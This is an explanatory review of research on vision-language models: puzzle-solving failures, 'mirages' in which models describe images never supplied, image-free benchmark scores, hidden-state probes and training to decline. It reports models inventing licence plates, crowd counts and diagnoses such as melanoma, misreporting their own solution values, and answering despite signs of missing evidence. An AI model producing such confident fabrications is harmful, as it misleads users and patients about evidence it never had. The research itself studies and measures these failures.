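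A model that reads single cards well might still misread them in a crowded grid, so the researchers showed four of the models the whole grid and asked about each card in turn. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question correctly for 362 of the 400 eight-card grids, but it chose a valid set for only 5.80% of those 362. That is nearly the same as its 5.75% rate over all 400, so misread cards explain almost none of its failures. InternVL3-8B chose a valid set for 13.37% of the 389 grids it read perfectly. The researchers did not run this test on the larger Gemma and Qwen models, so those models' perfect reading scores apply only to cards shown alone.

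### Whether the facts were available during the choice

Correct answers to separate questions do not prove that a model represented all the facts while it was choosing. Each question starts a new run. If the grid comes before the question, the visual tokens and the facts they carry are identical in every run. But answering a question about one card requires only that card's details to reach the answer position, while making a valid choice may require details from all eight.

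Dai and colleagues also asked four models to write out every card and then choose from their own transcription, which put the facts into the model's context as text. Separately, they gave the same transcriptions to an ordinary program that tries every possible set. The program received the conditions in a form it could read directly. These are the percentages of valid answers with eight cards:

| Model | Chose from the image | Wrote out the cards, then chose | Program using the same transcriptions |
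|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75 | 5.25 | 92.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.75 | 10.50 | 96.75 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.00 | 10.25 | 89.50 |

Gemma-3-4B usually left some cards out, which explains why the program failed on its transcriptions. The other three models nearly always wrote down enough to determine the answer, but they still chose the wrong one about nine times in ten. This is the study's best evidence that missing facts did not cause most of the errors.

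### Simpler versions of the task

To check whether the models had trouble finding cards in the grid or returning their names, the researchers described the right cards, for example by their costs, and asked which cards matched. With eight cards, four models named the right ones 65.75% to 97.50% of the time, while they chose valid sets in 5.75% to 12.50% of cases. Finding and naming cards was therefore not the main difficulty. But a model can match each description separately, so this test does not require combining facts from different cards.

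Next, the researchers applied only some of the conditions. With fewer conditions, more sets are valid, so guessing also becomes easier. The table shows results for the same four models with eight cards.

| Conditions | Average number of valid sets out of 56 | Guessing | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.3 | 65% | 90–96% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 37–56% |
| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 12–48% |
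| All | 1 | 1.8% | 6–14% |

The models were already weak at adding costs and weights and at checking compatibility. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.25%, 49.50% and 29.75% on the three partial versions. If it met each group of conditions independently at those rates, it would score about 14% on the full task, close to its actual 13.25%. The two smallest models did better than this estimate, and only Gemma-3-12B did clearly worse, scoring 14.25% when the estimate was about 26%. The estimate is crude because the conditions are not independent, but it suggests that most of these models lost little extra accuracy from having to satisfy all the conditions at once.

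Research on text-only instructions partly supports this. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) argues that helping models satisfy more constraints mainly requires making them more reliable on each one. But it found that Gemini Pro ranked second on single constraints and only eleventh overall, so skill with one constraint does not fully predict skill with many.

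Replacing the images with text helped most models, but not enough to solve the problem. Gemma-3-27B rose from 19.75% to 33.50% on eight-card grids, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 18.50% to 28.25%. Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse with text, falling from 12.50% to 9.75%.

The last control used a different puzzle, in which each card showed a one-way connection between two points and its cost, and the model had to find the cheapest route from A to H. Four models read all 16,000 cards correctly when shown one at a time. When shown 16 cards together, they found the right route in 13.25% to 42.50% of cases, even though the three correct connections were always the three cheapest cards. A stricter version without such cues showed the same gap between reading the cards and choosing the route. Here, using images instead of text made more of a difference for some models. Gemma-3-12B found 71.25% of the routes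 from text but 40.50% from images.

### Choosing without written steps

In all these tests, the models had to answer without working through the possible sets in writing. Dai and colleagues removed this restriction for Qwen3-VL-8B on 195 of the eight-card grids. When the model reasoned through every candidate and condition before answering, its score rose from 5.64% to 48.21%.

Of the 101 remaining failures, 91 contained no readable final answer, so wrong combinations account for only about ten. The researchers nevertheless interpret the failures as a sizeable gap that remains even with step-by-step reasoning. About 90% of the 104 readable answers were valid, though this may overstate the model's ability because the missing answers may have come from harder grids. Writing out its reasoning helped this model a great deal, but the other models did not benefit from writing out the facts.

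Text models have similar trouble when they cannot write out their steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions that combine facts they already know, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, not to more reasoning within a single pass through the network. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives theoretical limits on what such a pass can compute.

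### What the internal states contain

Dai and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. One predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid set, and the other predicted whether the model's answer would be valid. With eight cards in the image, the probes for card membership had average AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.729 across four models, while the probes for correctness reached only 0.521 to 0.611, close to chance. So there was little sign at this position that the answer would be wrong, though a signal might appear once the model has written a set.

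With four cards, the membership probes for Qwen2.5-VL-3B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 for every card, although the model chose correctly only 53% of the time. These results do not establish that the model had found the valid set but failed to report it. A cheap card that is compatible with many others is more likely to belong to the set, and a probe could use those facts without the model having combined them. A classifier given only the facts on the cards would be a useful baseline. Dai and colleagues do not claim that the models had solved the puzzle internally, and they note that separate predictions about each card need not form a valid set.

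They also used activation replacement. They changed one card outside the valid set so that it looked attractive, with a low cost and weight and the required colour, but was incompatible with the other items, which left the right answer unchanged. They kept the pairs of grids where the model was right on the original and wrong on the altered version, then copied the hidden states at every prompt position from the original run into the altered one, one layer at a time.

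For Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards, copying the states after the first layer corrected 96% of 99 errors. Copying them after layer 24 (of 36, counting from zero) still corrected 88%, but copying them after layer 27 corrected only 3%. When the states came from an unrelated grid, copying them after the first layer corrected none of the errors, and copying them after layer 27 corrected 2%.

The high figures at early layers are unsurprising, because replacing every prompt state after the first layer is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. The unrelated grids had different right answers, so a model that followed the copied states would get those cases wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on the copied states, but it does not show that the failed run already contained the right set.

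The sharp drop between layers 24 and 27 is more informative. The researchers did not replace states at the positions where the model wrote its answer, so those positions could use the copied information only by attending to the prompt in later layers. Most of the information needed for the answer had probably reached them by layer 27. This fits Zhou and colleagues' counting experiment, which also pointed to attention at layer 27 of this model.

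Replacing the states at only some prompt positions showed where the useful information was. After the first layer, replacing the image positions alone was enough to correct the errors, and replacing the text positions did nothing. By layer 24, replacing either set alone corrected over a third of the errors, after subtracting the share that unrelated states corrected, but replacing both corrected far more. Some of the information had therefore moved from the image positions to the text positions. The estimated depth at which replacement stopped working ranged from about 60% of the way through Gemma-3-4B (34 pairs) to at least 85% of the way through InternVL3-8B (60 pairs).

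### Faulty interpretation or ordinary difficulty

Ordinary difficulty with combinatorial reasoning explains most of the card errors better than a fault specific to images does. Gemma-3-27B still failed on two thirds of the grids when given all the facts as text, and Qwen3-VL-8B did far better when it could write out its reasoning. The models did draw a wrong conclusion from accurate facts, but a person who had to solve the puzzle at a glance would do the same.

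*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested easier reasoning. It gave four models simple facts, such as "Bob is curious", and a rule that led from those facts to a conclusion. When a rule required three facts, the models averaged 94.6% accuracy if all three were in text and 73.2% if all were in images. The average fell to 52.0% when one fact was in text, one in an image and one in audio. Guessing would score 25%. The models could recognise the facts almost perfectly and had little trouble with the logic in text, so difficult reasoning cannot explain this drop. In a related test with one relevant fact, asking the models to list the facts before reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy. The drop from mixing formats varied by model, and Phi-4 did about as well with mixed facts as with images alone.

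*DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on school chemistry and biology questions. Fifteen open models scored an average of 7.8 points higher in chemistry and 5.7 points higher in biology when they answered from their own description of an image than when they answered from the image itself. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the difference was less than one point. However, the result needs replication because the figures are oddly uniform. In chemistry, step-by-step reasoning from the image beat the description method by exactly 2.6 points in all three commercial models.

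### When a wrong choice becomes a confabulation

Confabulation requires a false or unfounded account, so a wrong set of cards is not enough to show it. The prompt told the models to return only a list of the chosen items. They could not explain their choice, express doubt or say that they had found no valid set, so the absence of doubt in their answers means little.

HW said his children were adopted, which reconciled their being adults with his supposed four-month marriage. A model would do something similar if it read all the prices correctly, chose A, B and D, and then gave their total cost as 25 or the price of D as only 9.

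A model can misreport its own solution even when the solution is correct. *ConstraintBench* (2026) asked six models to solve optimisation problems and report the value of their solution, such as its total cost or return. Each model misreported the value in 20 to 34 of 200 tasks. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. Some of the errors came from confusing units, so these may be ordinary slips.

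A model may not notice that its set breaks the budget because it fails to monitor its own work. *When Verification Fails* (2026) argues that models tend to check only the most prominent constraint and accept claims that violate others. In the card study, a general request to reconsider raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 14.00% to 30.50% with eight cards and from 24.75% to 61.75% with six. This suggests the model could correct some errors when prompted, though the second attempt also gave it more computation. Both Qwen models scored much lower after the same request, at least partly because they often broke the required answer format.

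A follow-up question about the total cost would help distinguish a mistake from a confabulation. If the model answers "28" and withdraws the set, it made a mistake that it can catch when asked. If it answers "25" and repeats that the set is valid, while still reading the prices as 13, 3 and 12, it is giving a false account of facts it can report correctly.

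## Descriptions of images that were never given

The models in the card puzzles combined accurate facts badly, but a model can also describe a picture in detail when it has no visual facts at all. *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that both assistants produced disturbing pictures when asked to restore a photograph that nobody had attached. When questioned about the results, they gave generic apologies.

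*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term *mirage* for cases where a model describes an image it never received, without expressing doubt or saying that the image is hypothetical. The paper distinguishes mirages, where the situation itself is false because there is no image, from hallucinations, where a model adds false details to a real situation, such as a fork to a photograph of broccoli.

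### Phantom-0

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote a benchmark called Phantom-0. It has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent models only the text of the questions, with no other instructions. If a question could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

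The frontier models tested, from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families, had average rates above 60%. A University of Virginia lesson plan about the paper lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates reached 90–100%.

The invented details were often specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures that supported its answer.

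The mirage rate doesn't quite match the definition of a mirage. GPT-5 checked whether each reply expressed doubt, but not whether it described an image, so a reply with general advice on how to read X-rays would count as a mirage if it never mentioned the missing image. The rate for a single category is also imprecise because each category has only ten questions.

The prompt also affects whether models acknowledge that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models did so more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces used for the tests. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed this difference. A model given this line has been told that an image exists, so its mistake is easier to understand, but it still has no basis for reporting any particular licence plate.

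### Invented diagnoses

The researchers used the same line about attachments when they asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases taken together were much more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

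Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias toward disease. The result covers only one model, and the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" of the user's own image. People who send such requests often have reason to worry, so a model that has learned from these cases could diagnose disease more often than it occurs in the general population. Comparing the invented diagnoses with those for real images submitted with similar requests would show whether the model diagnoses disease too often. Either way, if a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the user may receive a diagnosis of melanoma from a model that has no image to examine.

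### Tests on other models

In a related test before the mirage paper appeared, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often models still attempted an answer. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates of 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking when the prompts had strict output rules, such as requiring only an integer. With more lenient rules, the rates were 34.1% and 54%.

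OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing following the instructions over abstaining. That accounts for much of the increase, but GPT-5.2 still answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the rules were lenient. A bare integer is also a weaker example of a mirage than a description, because the required format doesn't let the model express doubt.

Newer models are not reliably better. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites a rate of 86.7% for OpenAI's older o3 model on questions about deleted images. GPT-5.1 therefore seems to have improved on o3, but GPT-5.2 lost all of that gain under strict output rules and more than a third of it under lenient ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception rates on representative user traffic but gives no separate score for missing images, so it doesn't show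 whether GPT-5.4 regained the lost improvement.

In a larger test, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% in 14 VLMs, using 19,004 samples from ten subject areas. The samples included blank, noisy and unrelated images, so the rates are not directly comparable with those on Phantom-0. The paper also presents a detector that uses a separate CLIP encoder to measure how well an image matches the question. Withholding answers when the match was poor cut the mirage rate to 7.5%.

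### The nearest case to gap-filling

When a model is wrong about a real picture, researchers have to estimate whether it encoded the evidence, but when no picture was given, they know it had no evidence to encode. Mirages therefore fit the gap-filling account more closely than any of the errors in earlier sections.

Phantom-0 also resembles the Geneva group's 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as Princess Lolita. No behaviourally spontaneous confabulator invented answers to more than four of those questions, whereas the models on average invented answers to more than 60% of Phantom-0's. Gap-filling therefore describes these models better than it describes the patients it was meant to explain. The comparison is loose, because "What is the license plate number shown?" presupposes a picture, while "What is a waterknube?" lets the person answer that there is no such thing.

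A mirage shows that a model can write a fluent visual description without perceiving anything. If Gemini-3-Pro can give the licence plate of a car in a picture that does not exist, then a rich description of a real junction is not evidence that the model encoded the junction. Mirages also don't support the claim that a model has encoded red when it calls a red light green. Only probes and interventions on runs with the real photograph can support that claim.

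### Benchmark scores without images

Invented descriptions can also lead to correct answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks with and without the images, and defined

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

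These scores look less dramatic when you account for guessing. The version of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, used in the study has yes/no questions. A model that got 65% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 77% (50 ÷ 65), even though it had learned nothing from the text.

The paper gives enough counts to work out the accuracies for three multiple-choice benchmarks. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers without images, then with them.

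| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |

Without the images, all three models still did clearly better than guessing. But Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47–55% of its accuracy on these benchmarks, well below the 70–80% average. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, which conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that the newest of the three models depended most on the images.

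Models can also legitimately get some questions right without the images. MicroVQA includes questions about hypotheses and experiments as well as about what a picture shows, and medical questions often come with a case history from which a doctor could make a good guess.

Other clues come more from the test than from medicine. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model could do very well on ReXVQA by learning patterns in the questions and answers. It is weak evidence about the radiologists' skill, because they had not practised on similar questions.

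To remove such questions, the researchers propose B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It left 23–26% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks in the table. Many of the discarded questions may have been answered correctly by luck. If three models each guessed at random and independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions. The method also tends to keep questions whose wording points toward a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1, when given the images, scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing.

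### Guessing and assuming

GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues asked it the same questions in two modes. In mirage mode, they left out the image without saying so. In guessing mode, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. The model was less accurate in guessing mode on all three benchmarks in the table. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode on 23, higher in guessing mode on five, and the same in both on two.

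The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the question when told to guess, but also draws on patterns learned from similar benchmarks when it assumes that an image exists. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which fits the idea that such patterns help.

However, besides correcting the model's assumption, the extra text asked for a reason and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to use the image it had been given. Asking for a reason in both versions would be a fairer comparison, and the experiment covers only one model. The result still matters for benchmarks. Many people who build them look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model to guess, and this will miss some questions that the model can answer when it isn't told to guess.

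### Correct diagnoses with invented findings

*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi et al., 2025) tested four models on 60 multiple-choice questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, chosen because the researchers judged them impossible to answer properly without the image. They asked the models to reason step by step, first with the correct image and then with a blank placeholder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over ten repetitions.

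| Model | Correct image | Blank image | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0 | 79.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 5.6 |

Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. Three of the models evidently got most of the information they needed from the written case history. Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's larger drop as evidence of the strongest visual grounding, but they also note that its score fell largely because it refused to answer. A model that refuses whenever the image is blank will show a large drop regardless of how well it reads real images.

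One question concerned a patient with complete heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers of the heart do not reach the lower ones. Given the real ECG, GPT-5-mini described the slow heartbeat and the lack of coordination between the chambers, and correctly recommended a pacemaker. Given the blank image, it described a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and again recommended a pacemaker.

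This is close to a veridical confabulation. The findings GPT-5-mini reported were roughly true of the patient's ECG, but it had no ECG to base them on. It may, however, have reasonably inferred its recommendation from the patient's history. A doctor reading the answer might take the ECG findings as independent confirmation of what the history suggests, when the model had derived those findings from the history.

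The same process can produce false findings. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was shown blank images in place of two brain scans, it described a bright signal from a contrast agent in one of them and chose the wrong answer. On a third question, GPT-5-mini correctly identified electrodes on a chest X-ray it had not seen and described their position. Its answer also contained the words "NO IMAGE!", so it may not count as a mirage, which must contain no expression of doubt.

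Felizzi and colleagues present one of GPT-4o's answers as a sound inference from text, without hallucination. GPT-4o diagnosed a harmless skin growth in a 73-year-old man from a description of the lesion's size, colour and texture. But it also cited small cysts and openings in the skin, which doctors usually see through a magnifying instrument, and the researchers' summary of the question text mentions neither. Unless the full question mentioned them, GPT-4o invented those findings too.

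### Labels and pairs in Mirage Probes

A model might also ignore an image that it has received and answer as it would without one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in hidden states. Since nobody can tell from an answer whether the model used the image, they ran every question with and without its image and labelled the answer with the image as follows:

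- It is *mirage-like* if both runs give the same answer and the texts use similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
- It is *non-mirage-like* if the run without the image says that the image is missing or expresses uncertainty because of it.
- It is *ambiguous*, and left out, if the model confidently answers without the image but the two answers or texts differ.

To stop the probes from simply learning the topic of a question, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. When one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another to a non-mirage-like one, they kept one answer of each kind as a contrastive pair, with the same image and nearly the same question.

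They trained probes on two open models, the 2-billion-parameter Ovis2.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. One kind of linear probe received the hidden states from the run with the image. Another, the difference probe, received those states minus the states from the run without the image. As a baseline, a simple classifier received only the words and word pairs in the answer. The table gives the percentage each classified correctly after training on contrastive pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

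| Model and benchmark | Words only | States with image | Difference in states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The 96–97% on VQA-RAD is not comparable with the 72–75%, because the difference probe is given two matched runs of the same question and the other probe is given only one. The labels also come from comparing those two runs. If the model says "I can't see an image" in one run and describes a lung in the other, the states will differ a great deal, and the probe can recover the label from that difference alone. Anyone who has both runs could get the label without a probe by reading the two answers.

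The 72–75% scores are better evidence that a single run contains some sign of the label. But on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probe for Qwen reached only about 57–58%, and the figure for Ovis on MedXpertQA comes from 18 training examples. For each result, the researchers also reported whichever of three ways of averaging the states did best on the test data, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

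Whatever the probes detect, the mirage label does not establish that a model ignored the image. A model could read an X-ray correctly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it, just as it can have good reasons to give the same answer after an image is blurred. The non-mirage label also doesn't establish that a model used the image, because a model that admits when an image is missing might still ignore images that are present.

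### Text shortcuts and invented visual content

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms. In a *textual bias*, the model takes the answer from clues in the question without engaging with visual content. In a *spurious image*, it builds false visual content in its hidden states and answers as if that content came from a picture. Removing clues from the questions would help prevent only textual biases.

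Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. Probes did best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions behind mirage-like answers needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question text helps a model, using what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

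A positive PHI means that the question makes the right answer more likely than a prompt with no content does. Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The text of the VQA-RAD questions therefore tended to make the right answer less likely, and the researchers conclude that the model must have relied on a spurious image instead.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that habitually answers "no" to questions about disease could produce a negative PHI and mirage-like answers without forming any visual content. The researchers also trained separate probes on questions that GPT-5-mini labeled as needing the image and questions it labeled as not needing it, but this did not make mirages easier to detect. They describe the two forms as a hypothesis that needs causal tests.

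Such a test could start with a probe trained on real X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. The case for a spurious image would be much stronger if, in a run without an image, the probe detected fluid before the model mentioned any, and replacing the corresponding activations changed the answer. The false content would have to be in the states for the text, because a run without an image has no visual tokens.

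### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train VLMs. Training normally shows a model an image V and a question Q and penalises it for giving the right answer A a low probability. The lowest average penalty for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). Their first proposition is that these differ by

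H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the photographs and always gives "yellow" a probability of 95% does only 0.29 bits worse per question than one that sees the colour perfectly. For traffic lights that are red half the time and green half the time, ignoring the image costs a full bit.

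The proposition is correct, but how much it explains depends on the data. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. In subjects near the top of that range, standard training does penalise a model for ignoring images.

Their second proposition concerns images that are missing or irrelevant. If the training data contain no such cases, the penalty does not depend on what the model does with them. Suppose the model then fills the gap with the kinds of image that usually accompany the question. Its answer becomes an average over those images:

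P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

This could explain the invented diseases, since people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong. According to the paper, the average is close to the answer for the single most likely image. But Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses varied over 200 attempts, which fits an average over many images better than the single most likely one. Either way, the researchers assume, but do not derive, that models handle a missing image like this. Some commercial developers already seem to train models for missing images, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o often declined to answer.

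### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the connector, to match each question more closely with its correct image than with incorrect ones. The second trains a small set of weights added to the language model. It uses four versions of each question, which pair it with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same subject area, and a wrong image from another area. The model should answer when given the correct image and decline in the other three cases.

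They applied both stages to ten open models, some more than once, for a total of 15 training runs. A language model judged each answer using a caption of the image. Mirage rates on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. People who checked a sample found that the judge counted too many answers as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

The improvement does not seem to come from the first stage, which on its own raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. This stage also differed from the version in the paper's mathematical proof, which left the rate almost unchanged when the researchers tried it. The second stage alone was very effective, and the researchers varied its training examples to find out why. The table shows, in percent, the model's mirage rates and how often it wrongly declined to answer when given the right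 image.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same area | Wrong image, other area | Declined with right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Right and blank images | 0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four versions | 0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

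Training only on correct images made the model more accurate on valid questions, but it then produced mirages for almost every blank or wrong image. This is good evidence for the second proposition's claim that ordinary training leaves these cases uncontrolled, although the model may also have unlearned an earlier habit of declining to answer. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions helped little, and training it with blank images did not help with wrong ones.

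The trained models were also much less affected by a demand for a direct answer, which resembles the strict output rules in OpenAI's test. The demand raised the original Qwen model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the rate of the model trained in both stages only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

The drawback is that the models more often decline to answer questions about the right image. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they declined in 3.5% to 25.0% of cases. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

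Wrong images from the same subject area as the question remained the hardest to reject. Averaged over four runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on these wrong images. A model can reject a black square without reading the question, but to reject another patient's X-ray it must compare the question with what the X-ray shows. The training also did not make Qwen2.5-VL-7B noticeably better at questions about images it did have, as its HallusionBench score rose only from 56.2% to 56.7%.

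## Internal signals of missing evidence that do not stop the answer

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline questions about blank or wrong images. The models may have learned to recognise missing evidence, or they may have already recognised it and learned only to act on it. In *TRAPSBench*, a video benchmark from August 2026, three researchers at Meta argue that VLMs often encode that a question has no answer but answer it anyway.

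### Matched videos with and without an answer

The researchers used a physics simulator to create 1,404 pairs of items. In each pair, one item has an answer and the other differs in a single way that makes the answer impossible to know. In one scenario a ball drops onto a seesaw, and the question is whether it ends up in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else. The answerable video shows the ball landing, and the unanswerable one stops too early. There are four kinds of pair:

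- In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome.
- In 500 pairs, the video stops before the outcome, in scenes such as tumbling dice, where tiny differences at the start change the result.
- In 202 pairs, the video stays the same but the question asks for a detail that the video does not show.
- In 500 pairs, the video stays the same but the question has a false premise, such as the weight of a colour.

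Three language models read each reply and decided by majority vote whether the VLM had abstained and whether its answer matched the simulator's result. The main measure is the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstentions − false abstentions)

Accuracy is the share of answerable items that the model gets right. Correct abstentions are the share of unanswerable items on which it abstains, and false abstentions are the share of answerable items on which it abstains. On the wall videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 73.9%, with 44.1% correct and 2.6% false abstentions, so its PECS was 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026), or about 0.31. A model that always or never abstains scores zero. PECS can't exceed accuracy, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with the physics.

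The researchers tested 16 models with a standard prompt that does not mention abstention and a guided prompt that adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. The table shows averages over the four kinds of pair for seven of the models, with the standard prompt first and the guided prompt second.

| Model | Correct abstentions (%) | False abstentions (%) | PECS |
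|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 / 78 | 1.5 / 4.3 | 0.292 / 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 / 83 | 1.5 / 4.2 | 0.199 / 0.564 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 / 64 | 0.7 / 1.7 | 0.126 / 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3 / 34 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.018 / 0.224 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 / 39 | 1.1 / 8.9 | 0.142 / 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 / 76 | 2.8 / 25.6 | 0.160 / 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35 / 46 | 9.6 / 12.7 | 0.079 / 0.101 |

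Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with the standard prompt, at 0.292. The large commercial models abstained far more often when told they could, and rarely did so on answerable items, which suggests they could already tell many unanswerable items from answerable ones. The three small open models at the bottom of the table gained much less. The researchers examined hidden states only in these three models, so the best behavioural evidence and the internal evidence come from different models.

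The standard prompt, however, tells the model that it is part of a robot, that its output directly informs control decisions, and that it should finish with an answer. A model that guesses may be doing what it was told. The judges also counted replies such as "neither" as abstentions when a question asked for a choice. This is a problem in the seesaw scenario, where "somewhere else" was one of the possible answers. The paper praises one Qwen model for hesitating when it said that the ball would enter neither bin, but that is a definite prediction.

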